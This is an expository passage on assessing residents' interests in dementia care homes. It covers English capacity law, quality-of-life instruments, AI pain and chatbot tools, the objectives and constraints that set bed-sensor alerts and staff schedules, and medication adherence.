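Care staff have to make decisions before philosophers are likely to agree on what a resident's interests are. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves and treats capacity as specific to each decision. Ruth may be able to decide whether to wear a sensor but not who should receive its data. When she lacks capacity for a decision, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests.

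Section 4 of the Act sets out how to determine Ruth's best interests. The decision-maker must consider whether she might regain capacity, and must help her take part in the decision as far as possible. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. Where practical, they must consult her carers and others with an interest in her welfare. They may not base the decision merely on her age, her appearance, or assumptions about her condition.

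The section doesn't rank past wishes above present ones, so it leaves the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser to whoever is making the decision. On medical treatment, though, the Act is closer to Dworkin's view, because a valid advance decision to refuse treatment binds doctors unless the person who made it has since done something clearly inconsistent with it.

Substituted judgment, which is common in American law, means choosing what the patient would choose if she were able. According to Jaworska's Stanford entry, the orthodox order is for a surrogate to follow a directive if one exists, otherwise to reconstruct the patient's choice from her past decisions and values, and to turn to best interests only when too little is known about those. "Best interests" in this order traditionally has a more generic meaning than in the English Act, covering what a reasonable person would want, such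 as comfort and freedom from pain.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors it said that states should stop using the best interests standard for adults. The committee said that when nobody can establish what someone wants, states should use the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences. The UK has ratified the convention but kept its best interests test, while the US has signed without ratifying. On one common reading, "will" means settled values and "preferences" means what someone wants now. If so, the phrase covers both sides of Margo's conflict but gives neither priority.

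All three tests require evidence about the individual. An English home that wants to put a sensor in Ruth's bedroom should have a note of what she has said about being watched, years ago and last week. A form signed by her daughter isn't a substitute for that note. Even if the daughter holds a power of attorney for welfare decisions, she has to apply the same test.

### Six instruments compared

Several instruments measure some of a resident's interests numerically. The best known in English social care is the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), which has a care home version called ASCOT-CH4.

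| Instrument | What it covers | Who supplies the answers | Time and repeat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCOT-CH4 | Control over daily life, personal cleanliness, food and drink, safety, social life, occupation, accommodation, dignity | A trained rater, who observes the resident and interviews her, staff and family | Probably hours per resident; practical before and after a change |
| QUALIDEM | Nine areas, including mood, restlessness, relationships, feeling at home and having something to do | Care staff, from the resident's recent behaviour | 37 items, or 18 in very severe dementia; about 15 minutes, so every few months is realistic |
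| DEMQOL | Feelings, memory, everyday life | The resident, in an interview | 28 questions; suits mild to moderate dementia |
| DEMQOL-CH | Much the same, seen from outside | Care staff, on a form | Short enough for routine use |
| Dementia Care Mapping | What residents do, and their mood and engagement | A trained observer in shared rooms | A record every five minutes for up to six hours; once or twice a year |
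| QOL-ACC | Independence, mobility, pain management, emotional wellbeing, social connections, activities | The resident where possible, with help or through an informant if not | Six questions; Australian homes report results every quarter |

Choosing an instrument partly means choosing a theory of welfare. In Dementia Care Mapping, an observer records how people seem from moment to moment. This stays close to felt experience, so Ruth's afternoon with the musical would score higher than the garden. ASCOT is closer to capabilities and preferences. Its top level in every domain means that the resident's own wishes are fully met, so the garden would probably score higher. On QUALIDEM, restlessness lowers the quality-of-life score, so a drowsy resident can score better on some items. Agitation scales are narrower still, since they record only difficult behaviour.

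Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when the resident hasn't changed. *The acceptability and feasibility of using the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.76 between raters for ASCOT, which means that about three quarters of the variation in scores came from real differences between residents and the rest from the raters and chance. For residents who lacked the capacity to consent, the correlation was only 0.62.

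Towers, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring quality of life in care homes when self-report is challenging*, applied ASCOT-CH4 to 475 residents of 54 homes in south-east England. The residents' scores had a standard deviation of 0.17. Combined with the reliability figures, this gives a rough estimate of how far a resident's score has to move before anyone can be fairly sure the difference is more than noise. If different raters score her before and after a change, it has to move by about 0.23, or about 0.29 if she lacks capacity. Those are large movements on a scale that runs from −0.17 to 1. Averages over many residents are much steadier, so ASCOT is better suited to judging a system across a home than to adjusting its settings for one person.

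The other instruments also have weaknesses. DEMQOL is reasonably reliable in mild to moderate dementia, but the interview stops working as the disease advances. QUALIDEM's reliability varies across its subscales. Dementia Care Mapping depends on how well observers have learned the codes, and because observers stay out of bedrooms, they miss any distress residents experience there. QOL-ACC is quick but has no question about dignity or how staff treat residents.

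### Scoring Ruth with ASCOT

ASCOT has four levels in each domain: ideal, no needs, some needs and high needs. "No needs" means nothing worse than the trivial problems anyone might have, and "high needs" means a problem that would damage health if it went on. *Ratings of current and expected SCRQoL by domain (CH4)* (2022), from PSSRU, the University of Kent research unit that developed ASCOT, gives raters examples of each level. SCRQoL stands for social care-related quality of life. The rater scores Ruth as she is now, and then as she would be if the home's help stopped and nobody else stepped in.

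*Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) INT4 guidance* (Smith, Rand and colleagues, 2026) lists the weight for each level, based on studies of what the public and people who use care consider important. The table below applies those weights to Ruth.

| Domain | Ruth now | Weight | Without the home | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over daily life | Some needs: staff are too busy to let her into the garden | 0.541 | High needs | 0.000 |
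| Personal cleanliness | Ideal: she wears her own scarves and has her nails painted | 0.911 | Some needs | 0.265 |
| Food and drink | No needs: good meals, but she has to choose a day ahead | 0.775 | High needs | 0.184 |
| Personal safety | No needs: she is safe because she stays indoors | 0.452 | High needs | 0.114 |
| Social life | Some needs: she sits with others but they rarely talk | 0.497 | High needs | 0.241 |
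| Occupation | Some needs: she is often bored | 0.567 | Some needs | 0.567 |
| Accommodation | No needs: her room is clean but not very homely | 0.780 | High needs | 0.288 |
| Dignity | No needs: staff are polite and considerate | 0.637 | Fixed at no needs | 0.637 |
| Total | | 5.160 | | 2.296 |

Dignity is fixed in the comparison because ASCOT defines it as the effect of how staff help someone, and without the home there would be no help to rate. The formula is:

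Score = 0.203 × total weight − 0.466

Ruth's score now is 0.203 × 5.160 − 0.466 = 0.58. Without the home it would be 0.00, so the home's estimated benefit to her is 0.58. The averages in Towers and colleagues' sample were 0.76 with care and 0.10 without it, so Ruth is doing noticeably worse than the average resident in the study. A resident with no needs in any domain also scores 0.76.

A score of 1 means ideal in every domain, and a score of 0 means a life that the general public considers no better than being dead. Ruth might well reject such a harsh rating of her life at home alone with her television. The scale relies on members of the public imagining lives they haven't led, the same weakness Dresser found in advance directives.

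In the garden example, the choice of measure can reverse the decision. PSSRU gives a similar example, in which a resident who can't go out because staff are short has some needs for control but can still have no needs for safety. Suppose the home unlocks the door and installs a sensor that alerts a carer when Ruth seems lost. If she now has adequate control over her day and enough to do, her ASCOT score rises by 0.15. If she feels less than adequately safe outside, she loses 0.03, or 0.07 at the lowest level of safety. Her score would therefore be higher with the door unlocked, although a home that only counted falls would keep it locked.

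The total score shouldn't be used alone, though. When raters find high safety needs, PSSRU tells them to report those needs through the agreed procedure, whatever the other scores are.

ASCOT's comparison with life without the home doesn't help much in judging a sensor, because the home would still be there if someone removed the sensor. In the standard interview version, the interviewer can instead name one specific service, so a buyer could ask residents to imagine their lives without the sensor and with everything else unchanged. But that question is difficult even for someone without dementia.

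### How far residents, staff and family disagree

Fewer than a third of the residents in Towers and colleagues' combined sample could complete an ASCOT interview. In the later of the two studies, fewer than 25% could choose an answer from a structured questionnaire, but about 60% could give their views in a flexible conversation. About two thirds of the combined sample had the capacity to consent to the research. Evidently, many people who can't complete a questionnaire still have opinions, and sometimes they can make decisions too.

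The usual fallback is an informant report from staff or family. In the same study, staff and trained raters gave different ratings for between 27% and 56% of residents, depending on the domain, and staff usually rated one level higher. If a carer rated Ruth one level higher for control, social life and occupation, her score would rise from 0.58 to 0.78 without any change in her life. That is a bigger increase than she would get from the garden.

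Staff may give generous ratings because they are partly rating their own work. They may also report their own preferences instead of the resident's. Tian and colleagues found that professional carers projected what they would want in their own old age onto the people they looked after. PSSRU's *care home interview schedule (CHINT4-HD FS)* (2022), for staff and family, deals with this by including space for the interviewer to note where the informant's personal opinion differs from what they think the resident feels. Any informant report is more useful if it separates the informant's opinion from their view of what the resident feels.

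Studies that compare informants' ratings with residents' own have mostly found a gap in the opposite direction. Relatives in particular tend to rate life with dementia as worse than the person with dementia does. This doesn't contradict the ASCOT result, because a trained rater looks for unmet needs that a resident may have stopped noticing. Whose rating is right depends on the theory of welfare. If welfare consists of felt experience, a resident who says she is content is the best judge. On a capability view, her contentment isn't enough, since she may be content only because she has forgotten that there is a garden.

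A home should get the answers from the same source before and after it installs an AI system. If it uses trained raters before and its own staff afterwards, its average score will probably go up even if the system has no effect.

Pain should be measured separately, because a good ASCOT score doesn't show that a resident is comfortable. Towers and colleagues found essentially no correlation between residents' current ASCOT scores and staff ratings of their pain. They suggest that round-the-clock care may reduce the effect of pain on daily life, but acknowledge that care homes may fail to recognise pain. The University of Kent's *ASCOT for Care Homes* offers an extended version that adds pain, low mood and anxiety.

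### What AI can measure

AI assessment is also most advanced for pain. The Department of Health and Social Care considers facial analysis particularly useful for people who can't or are reluctant to say that they are in pain. PainChek has 42 yes-or-no items. The software fills in only the nine about the face, and the carer enters the other 33. A total of 7 to 11 counts as mild pain and 16 or more as severe. If the software detected every facial sign of pain and the carer recorded no other signs, the resident would score nine, which counts as mild pain.

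Barratt describes PainChek as independently validated, but cites a 2017 study by Atee, Hoti and colleagues that was co-written by the tool's inventors. The study compared PainChek with the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper checklist for people who can't speak for themselves, and found that their scores correlated at about 0.88. This is good evidence that PainChek can replace the paper checklist, but weaker evidence that either one matches what residents feel, because both depend on an observer. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a tool that always scored five points too high would correlate perfectly with an accurate one.

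PainChek's scores seem most useful for following one resident over time, for example before and after a dose of painkiller. They would make a poor target for a care home, because staff could lower its average score by assessing residents while they sit still, when a bad hip hurts least.

Conversational tools are at an earlier stage. Welzijn.AI is a Dutch voice chatbot that asks older people about mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and mental health, the topics of a standard health questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. One language model holds the conversation, and another step summarises the answers to each topic as a score from 1 to 5 (van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025, *Welzijn.AI*). The system also analyses features of speech that researchers have linked to mental wellbeing, such as pitch and how well the person keeps to a topic.

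In principle this suits care homes well, because the software turns ordinary conversation into scores, and far more residents can manage a conversation than a questionnaire. In Towers and colleagues' more recent study, the difference between the two groups was more than a third of residents. A chatbot could also question residents every week, while a trained rater might visit twice a year.

But van Dijk and colleagues evaluated what people thought of the system, not whether its scores were right. They interviewed six experts, held a design session and showed a static mock-up to 20 older people with an average age of 83. One of the experts, a clinical psychologist, pointed to the lack of validation. Others wondered how the system would know what is normal for a particular person. Newer language models would probably summarise conversations better than the one the team used, but they wouldn't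 solve the problem of residents who don't complain to anyone, even their doctors.

Another problem is that the EQ-5D-5L has no question about control, company or dignity. When Towers and colleagues compared residents' current ASCOT scores with EQ-5D scores supplied by staff, the correlation was only 0.22. Even a chatbot that estimated EQ-5D scores perfectly would therefore reveal little about most of what ASCOT measures. A developer could instead write a version based on ASCOT's domains, but would have to validate it by comparing its scores with those of trained raters for the same residents, including people with advanced dementia.

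Until someone does that, a home could judge an AI system by combining existing measures. It could use QOL-ACC every quarter for residents who can answer, and ASCOT-CH4 before and after installation for a sample that includes those who can't. It could check for pain separately. AI scores can help staff decide whom to visit first, but they shouldn't be the main evidence that the same vendor's product works, especially if the product is a companion robot that asks residents how they feel after trying to cheer them up.

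## Writing the objective: weights, limits and individual settings

A trained rater might assess Ruth twice a year, but a bed sensor needs a rule it can apply every night. Its objective therefore has to use things the home records all the time, such as bed exits, alerts and staff minutes, which leave out some of what matters to Ruth. How much harm this omission does depends partly on what else needs the same staff's time, and partly on how hard people or software optimize the measures in the objective.

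### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists studied this problem in human employees first. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a flat wage even when they could measure and reward output. They argued that most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part draws attention away from the others.

In a simple version of their model, a carer divides her time between answering alerts and keeping residents company. The system logs the time she spends on alerts, and the home pays her a bonus b for each hour of it. Nothing logs company, so it earns no bonus. She chooses her hours to maximise

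wage + b × alert hours − C(alert hours + company hours)

where C is what the effort costs her. C depends only on the total, so an hour of company tires her as much as an hour of alerts but earns less. However small the bonus is, she does best by spending all her working time on alerts. Without a bonus she has no reason to favour either task, and if she is willing to do a fair amount of work for her wage, the home can simply ask her to split her time. A flat wage can therefore be the better choice even when the home can measure alert times perfectly. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it.

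Bonuses can pull people toward the work they reward, although most real carers would sit with a frightened resident whatever the bonus scheme. In a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, Hong, Hossain and colleagues found that a bonus for quantity made workers sacrifice quality (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*).

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, under which the US government began publishing quality measures for individual homes in 2002. Homes' scores then improved on the published aspects of care and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that much the same staff had shifted their attention to the published aspects. Lu also found, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, that nonprofit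 homes reacted as strongly as for-profit ones. Better form-filling could explain some of the improvement, but it's hard to see how it would make the unpublished scores worse.

Attention also depends on when measurement happens. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that nursing homes improved in several core areas for an inspection and lost nearly all of the improvement as soon as the inspection ended.

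AI could make the imbalance worse. Sensors make measuring response times almost effortless, while the companionship carers give residents is about as hard to measure as it was in 1991. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a task being easy to measure is not a good enough reason to reward it. They suggest that an employer could instead restrict whatever competes with the unmeasured work, for example by limiting the time carers spend on screens. It could also divide the jobs, so that one carer answers alerts and another spends the evening with residents and has no target. A home with only two carers on at night would struggle to divide the jobs this way.

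### Optimising an incomplete objective

A carer has her own reasons to do work that her bonus doesn't reward, but software has no such reasons unless someone builds them in. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation or enforce anything that nobody can verify. Employees fill many of the gaps using ordinary knowledge of what their employer would want.

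Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a machine whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. They proved that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimising a fixed incomplete objective will eventually make the person worse off than at the start. If the omitted features can also fall far enough, the person's welfare will eventually drop below any given level, however low.

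Their example is a content feed, but the same arithmetic works for an invented care home. Suppose residents care about safety at night, quick responses, walking and company, and a resident's welfare is the sum of the four levels. Reaching level x in any one of them takes x² units of staff effort, and the home has 100 units.

| | Safety and quick responses | Walking and company | Software's score | Welfare |
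|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 each | 4 each | 8 | 16 |
| After using up the spare effort | 5.8 each | 4 each | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| At the end | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The software optimises only safety and quick responses. At first it uses the 36 units of effort that nobody was using, and welfare rises almost to its maximum of 20, so a pilot study that ended at this point (the middle row) would have reported a success. After that, the software can raise its score only by taking effort from walking and company, and residents end up worse off than before the home installed it.

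The theorem depends on several assumptions. One is that increasing any feature far enough becomes either impossible or not worth the losses in other features. (Formally, for any level of welfare, the set of feasible states that give at least that level is compact.) Diminishing returns can satisfy this assumption, and they seem realistic for care. Another assumption is that an omitted feature can fall very low. In the example the floor is zero, which limits the loss, but a resident could still end up never leaving her chair or talking to anyone.

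The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the machine optimises without limit while nobody changes its objective or turns it off. A bed sensor has only a few settings, and relatives, staff and inspectors can all object to how it is used. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what a sensor will do, but it is more relevant to software that continually adjusts the rota for a whole home.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed two remedies. The first is to make the machine hold every omitted feature at its present level. Gains in its score are then real gains, provided the objective values the included features correctly. This is difficult in practice because someone has to know which features were omitted. The second is to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the features where a little more effort would then do the most good. This works if the machine doesn't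 waste resources and changes things slowly compared with how often people revise the objective.

In the invented home, a review at the middle row would show that one more unit of effort adds about 1/8 of a point of welfare if it goes to walking, but only 1/12 if it goes to safety. That would be the time to add walking and company to the objective. A paired measure is a practical way to notice this difference.

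### Weights, constraints, rankings and personal settings

Once a home knows what it wants to include, it still has to choose how to combine the parts. A weighted sum multiplies each part by how much it matters and adds them up. For the bed sensor, with M for the harm from a missed exit, F for the harm from a false alarm and H for the burden of an hour of staff time, the system would minimise

M × missed exits + F × false alerts + H × staff hours

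This form is useful because every part affects the result, and anyone who sees the weights can dispute them. Its drawback is that a large enough gain in one part can make up for any loss in another. If H were high enough, for example, savings in staff hours would justify any number of missed exits.

The weights also tend to be based on things that already have a price. *An Analytics-based Decision Support System for Resource Planning under Heterogeneous Service Demand* (2021) plans nursing home staffing by minimising total labour cost, with penalties for having too many or too few staff. The penalty for too few is the cost of calling in temporary workers, so an hour that a resident spends waiting for one to arrive adds nothing to the total.

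A constraint sets a limit instead of a price:

Minimise missed exits, with no more than three false alerts per resident per week

Constraints suit anything that shouldn't be traded away for gains elsewhere. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, treat privacy and safety as limits on what a system may sense, store and share. Constraints can also reconcile the goals of several parties. *Trade-off between stakeholders' goals in the home care* models the goals of three parties as alternative objectives and uses thresholds to include all of them in one plan.

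Doing better than a limit does not improve a system's score. If the limit is three false alerts a week and more alerts catch more exits, three will become normal for everyone, including residents who could have had one. Too many limits can also leave no setting that meets them all.

A strict ranking deals with goals in order:

Minimise missed exits, and consider false alerts only when two settings miss equally many

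Ranking the goals avoids the need to set weights, but the lower-ranked goals may never affect the result. If catching risky exits ranked first, a setting that caught one more a year would win even if it woke everybody every night. Ranking works better when options often tie on the higher goals, because the lower ones can then decide between them. *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021) describes a scheduling tool, used by homes in Toronto, that in effect ranks its goals. It follows every scheduling rule, covers as much demand as possible and gives most nurses their preferred shifts. Many rotas cover the same shifts, which leaves plenty of room for preferences, although the tool used only the nurses' preferences and not the residents'. It also cut the time needed to produce most schedules to 15 minutes, from what could be tens of hours.

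The home can also give each resident her own weights, or let her choose her own setting. Residents differ, and they are the ones who get woken or fall. Many can express a preference if someone asks in the right way. Kleynen, Braun and colleagues, in *The development of the MIBBO*, used photographs to ask 133 residents of long-term care which physical activities they liked. About 86% could complete the interview, which took half an hour on average. When the team repeated it a week later, agreement was only 69%, so the home shouldn't fix a setting for a year based on a single interview. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend letting people review, pause or reset any personalisation.

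Even when residents can choose their own settings, most probably keep the default, so whoever sets it makes most of the choices. Some residents will ask for fewer alerts to avoid being a nuisance, like the woman who never rang her bell. One resident's choice also uses staff time that others need, so a home that offers personal settings still needs a limit on the total staff time they use.

### Scheduling care around residents' preferred times

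Research on care schedules has examples of objectives that start from what residents want. Usual practice can be very different. *Capacity planning in healthcare* (Moeke and Bekker, 2020) reproduces a letter in which a Dutch nursing home department explains that "none of the clients receive care by appointment".

Lieder and colleagues (2015) assigned tasks to carers so as to minimise residents' waiting, within a shift pattern that was already fixed. Later researchers have optimised the shifts as well. Moeke and Bekker's version minimises backlog, which is care that residents wanted by now and haven't had. For each five-minute interval,

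next backlog = current backlog + new work − staff on duty

or zero if that would be negative. The objective is the sum of the backlog over the whole morning. The constraints fix the number of shifts and require at least one carer on duty at all times.

They apply this to a department called Jupiter, where 12 residents want help between 6:30 and 10:30 and the home has four two-hour shifts to fill. With two carers on duty throughout, residents wait 90 minutes in total and the work runs 20 minutes over. If one shift starts at 6:30, one at 8:00 and two at 8:30, total waiting falls to 35 minutes. Better task assignment cuts it to 5 minutes, although some care then starts early, by 15 minutes in total. All three schedules use eight staff hours, so the efficiency gain goes to the residents.

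Under the new shifts, however, two residents who used to get help on time now have to wait, because only one carer is on duty early in the morning. The total backlog is the same whichever residents wait.

Averages have the same problem. In another of Moeke and Bekker's examples, three residents wait 19, 4 and 1 minutes, and the average of 8 hides the long wait. They suggest targets such as starting 95% of planned tasks within 15 minutes of the preferred time. In *care on demand in nursing homes*, Moeke and van Eeden proposed that at least 80% of residents in a Belgian nursing home should get help within 10 minutes of pressing the call button. But under a target like this, helping a resident who has already waited 11 minutes no longer improves the score. Software that optimised strictly for the target would answer new calls first and could leave her waiting all night. A limit on the longest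 wait would prevent that.

van der Breggen (2014), in *Optimization of the scheduling problem in nursing homes*, a master's research paper, included the longest delay in a weighted sum:

Z = λ₁ × visits by carers from another department + λ₂ × total minutes late + λ₃ × longest delay

The first term is included because residents would rather not have a different carer at every visit. In a test with three carers and 62 visits, van der Breggen compared a weight of zero on that term with a weight of 100, keeping the other two weights at one. Visits by carers from the other department fell from 23 to 12. Total lateness rose from 1,164 minutes to 1,281, but the longest delay fell from 147 minutes to 82. Both runs stopped before the software had finished searching, so some of these differences may not be due to the change in weight.

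The weight of 100 implies that a familiar carer is worth 100 minutes of lateness. Van der Breggen tried 50, saw little effect and doubled it, so the figure didn't come from residents. Staffing mattered far more than the weight. With seven carers instead of three and no weight on familiar carers, two visits were late, by ten minutes in total.

van Brummelen (2018), in *Optimizing shift scheduling and task allocation in long-term care facilities*, applied the backlog approach to a Dutch home for 15 people with disabilities. Each resident draws up a list of preferred times with a senior carer, and the home aims to keep within 15 minutes of them. The model produced lower waiting times than the home's own shift pattern from the same 33 staff hours. These results are mostly calculations from past or example data, and a carer who stops to comfort someone will upset any timetable.

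Preferred times may also reflect the home's habits. Moeke and Bekker describe a department where many residents needed the toilet at about 17:00 because staff served tea at 16:00, a time that suited the staff. A schedule built around the 17:00 peak would serve residents more promptly, but it would not take into account when they wanted tea.

### A bed-exit sensor with two settings

In this invented example, a home has bed-exit sensors for 20 residents, who together make ten risky exits a week. Alert threshold A is more sensitive than threshold B. Each alert takes six minutes of staff time, and each false alert disturbs a sleeping resident.

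| Per week | Threshold A | Threshold B | No sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky exits caught | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Risky exits missed | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| False alerts | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Staff time on alerts | 20.9 hours | 4.6 hours | 0 |

Leaving staff time aside, the harm is M + 200F under A and 4M + 40F under B. A is better only if 3M is greater than 160F, that is, if one missed exit is worse than about 53 disturbances. If a missed exit is less harmful than about seven disturbances, having no sensor is best.

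The daughter, who considers a missed exit 99 times as bad as a false alarm, would therefore choose A, and the night worker, who considers it nine times as bad, would choose B. But if an hour of staff time counts as much as ten disturbances, the ratio needed to choose A rises from 53 to 108, and the daughter would choose B too.

The form of the objective matters as much as the weights:

| Objective | Setting it leads to |
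|---|---|
| Miss as few risky exits as possible | A |
| Spend as little staff time as possible on alerts | No sensor |
| Catch as many as possible, with at most three false alerts per resident per week | B |
| Let each resident choose | A mixture |

Suppose five residents choose A, twelve choose B and three want no alerts. If risky exits and false alerts are spread evenly among the 20, the home catches 5.9 risky exits a week and spends 8 hours on alerts. That is slightly fewer exits caught than if everyone had B, and it uses almost twice as much staff time. A manager who looked only at falls and workload would conclude that letting residents choose had made things worse, even though every resident now has the setting she wanted. But residents who make the most risky exits might be more likely to choose A, and the mixture could then catch more than B does.

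Alerts also affect residents without a sensor. If two carers each work ten-hour nights, alerts at threshold A take about 15% of their time. Moeke and Bekker estimate that when two night carers are busy 80% of the time with tasks of about three minutes, around 20% of residents wait more than ten minutes for help. The same queueing formula gives about 5% when the carers are busy 65% of the time. So if they were already 65% busy, threshold A could roughly quadruple the share of residents who wait that long, while threshold B would raise it to only about 7%.

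M is the hardest number to estimate, because a missed exit usually doesn't lead to a fall. Suppose that one in 20 risky exits ends in a fall if nobody comes, and that a carer who answers the alert arrives in time to prevent half of those falls. By catching three more exits a week, A would then prevent about four falls a year. Each fall prevented would involve about 2,100 disturbances and 217 hours of staff time. The home might put those hours to better use running exercise classes or helping residents get to the toilet.

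Real alarms may not even do that well. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* cites a 2018 review of two hospital trials in which patients with bed or chair alarms were 0.93 times as likely to fall as other patients. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so the alarms might have prevented most falls or doubled them. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* cites a larger trial in which using more alarms had no significant effect on falls. The device tested in that paper caught every exit, with 32% nuisance alarms. Threshold A's false alert rate is much higher, at 96%, mainly because the example counts an alert as correct only when the exit was risky.

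The systematic review *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care* found that the most common criticism of alarms was that they don't work on their own, followed by staff becoming so used to them that they stop responding. The studies it covered also reported benefits where homes introduced alarms properly. With threshold A, a carer would find nothing wrong on 200 of 209 trips. If carers stopped responding to some alarms as a result, they might catch fewer than nine exits.

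### Safety and the right to take risks

Alarms can cause harms besides disturbed sleep. Hospital nurses interviewed for *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* reported that the noise made some patients more agitated, particularly those with cognitive impairment. Poor sleep also raises the risk of falling, so false alarms can make residents less safe. CMS warns inspectors in its guidance that residents may keep still to avoid setting off an alarm they can hear, so the alarm can restrain them without physical contact.

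Even a silent and perfectly accurate alarm wouldn't settle whether a resident may choose to take the risk. In 1972 the American writer Robert Perske called the freedom to take risks the "dignity of risk", arguing that people with learning disabilities were being protected from ordinary life. People who live at home get up in the dark whenever they like, and moving into a care home doesn't obviously give anyone else the right to stop them. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity.

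But a broken hip can end a resident's freedom to walk altogether, and staff have a duty to keep residents safe and may be blamed for a fall. These are good reasons to explain the risk carefully and offer safer ways of getting up, but weaker reasons to overrule a resident who understands and accepts the risk, especially since there is little evidence that alarms prevent falls.

A right like this fits best in an objective as a constraint. If it were a term in a weighted sum, a large enough expected reduction in falls would outweigh it, and the residents most likely to fall would lose it first. The rule for the bed sensor could be that when a resident who is able to decide turns her alerts off, neither the software nor the manager may turn them back on to improve the fall count.

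A home that respects residents' choices to refuse alerts may record more falls, and a contract or rating based on the raw count would penalise it. The home's targets would have to allow for this. The home could separately report falls among residents who had refused alerts, but somebody outside the home would need to check the refusals, because a form refusing alerts would be even easier to produce than the schizophrenia diagnoses that some US homes over-reported.

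If Ruth can't weigh up the risk of a fall at night, someone has to decide in her best interests. One option between threshold A and no alert at all is for the sensor to send a silent alert to the carer's phone only if Ruth hasn't returned to bed within ten minutes. She could go to the toilet in private most nights, but if she fell, she might lie on the floor for ten minutes before anyone knew.

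## Setting a target for adherence

Residents can refuse medicine, just as they can refuse alarms. A reminder robot may prompt a resident to take a tablet, record whether she took it and tell a nurse if she didn't. The obvious target for the robot is the share of prescribed doses that residents take. This share is easy to record, and taking the doses is often good for residents, but it doesn't distinguish doses that residents chose not to take from doses missed through the home's mistakes.

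Adherence is how far a resident takes her prescribed medicine or follows a prescribed routine. Care-plan compliance is how far staff follow her care plan, for example by offering the tablet at 8 pm with food. If a carer forgets the evening round, the missed dose is a failure of compliance, because the resident hasn't refused anything. It is a failure of adherence if she spits the tablet out after the carer has followed the plan in full.

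Care-planning software mostly records compliance by staff, because they use it to tick off tasks. An electronic medication record covers both staff compliance and resident adherence, provided that staff enter "refused" and "not offered" as different codes. A reminder robot or automatic dispenser records what the resident does more directly, although a dispenser may only detect that a compartment opened, not that anyone swallowed the tablet.

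Many medication errors are made by the people who prescribe, supply and give the medicine rather than by residents. *Care homes' use of medicines study* (2009), by Barber, Alldred and colleagues, covered 256 residents of English homes. The residents took eight medicines each on average, and about 70% were affected by at least one error in prescribing, dispensing, monitoring or giving the medicine. *Medicines in health and adult social care*, from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), found that the error adult social care services reported most often was giving the wrong dose. Software that followed up every missed dose with the resident would often be contacting the wrong person.

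### What a refusal can mean

A target for doses taken counts every refusal as a failure. CQC's guidance on hidden medicine lists several possible reasons for refusing: an unpleasant taste, side effects, trouble swallowing, not understanding what the medicine is for, and religious or personal beliefs. These need different responses. A liquid version may help someone who can't swallow tablets, and a lower dose may help someone whose tablets make her dizzy. If a resident understands the consequences, her refusal doesn't need correcting, and English law allows it even if her family thinks she is being foolish.

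The prescription may also be out of date. A drug that prevents heart attacks over ten years offers little to someone who probably has one year left. Hølmkjær, Rozing and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of deprescribing antidepressants in nursing home residents with dementia*, note that doctors commonly prescribe antidepressants to residents with dementia despite limited evidence that they work and a high risk of side effects. Their Danish trial tested an intervention aimed at doctors and how they work with nursing home staff, rather than at residents.

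Deprescribing means reducing or stopping medicines whose harms or burdens outweigh their benefits. *Deprescribing preventive medications in older adults with advanced frailty* pooled studies of people who were very frail, had dementia or were near the end of life. *Medication safety in older adults in India* reports the same results and says they came from 15 studies of more than 33,000 people, only some of them in nursing homes.

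| Outcome | Risk after stopping, relative to continuing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death, all studies | 1.15 | 0.98 to 1.35 |
| Death, randomised trials only | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.19 |
| Hospital admission | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.07 |
| Falls | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.09 |
| Fractures | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.25 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference in quality of life. But the trials are compatible with anything from 19% fewer deaths to 19% more, and the evidence on deaths was of very low certainty. *Medication safety in older adults in India* warns against reading the results as proof that stopping is safe. A much larger synthesis, cited in *Appropriateness over Numbers*, pooled 259 studies of more than 300,000 older adults and also found no significant change in deaths (odds ratio 0.96, interval 0.84 to 1.09).

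Some people get worse after deprescribing. *Outcomes of deprescribing for people with life-limiting conditions* found that most studies reported no significant change in cognition or psychiatric symptoms, but in one, by Bogaerts and colleagues, psychiatric symptoms worsened and distress increased. Three studies in the review reported fewer falls.

So a home shouldn't aim for either fewer medicines or more doses taken. The evidence supports treating a refusal as a reason to check the prescription, since for many preventive drugs it's unclear that the resident loses much by missing doses.

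### Medicine hidden in food

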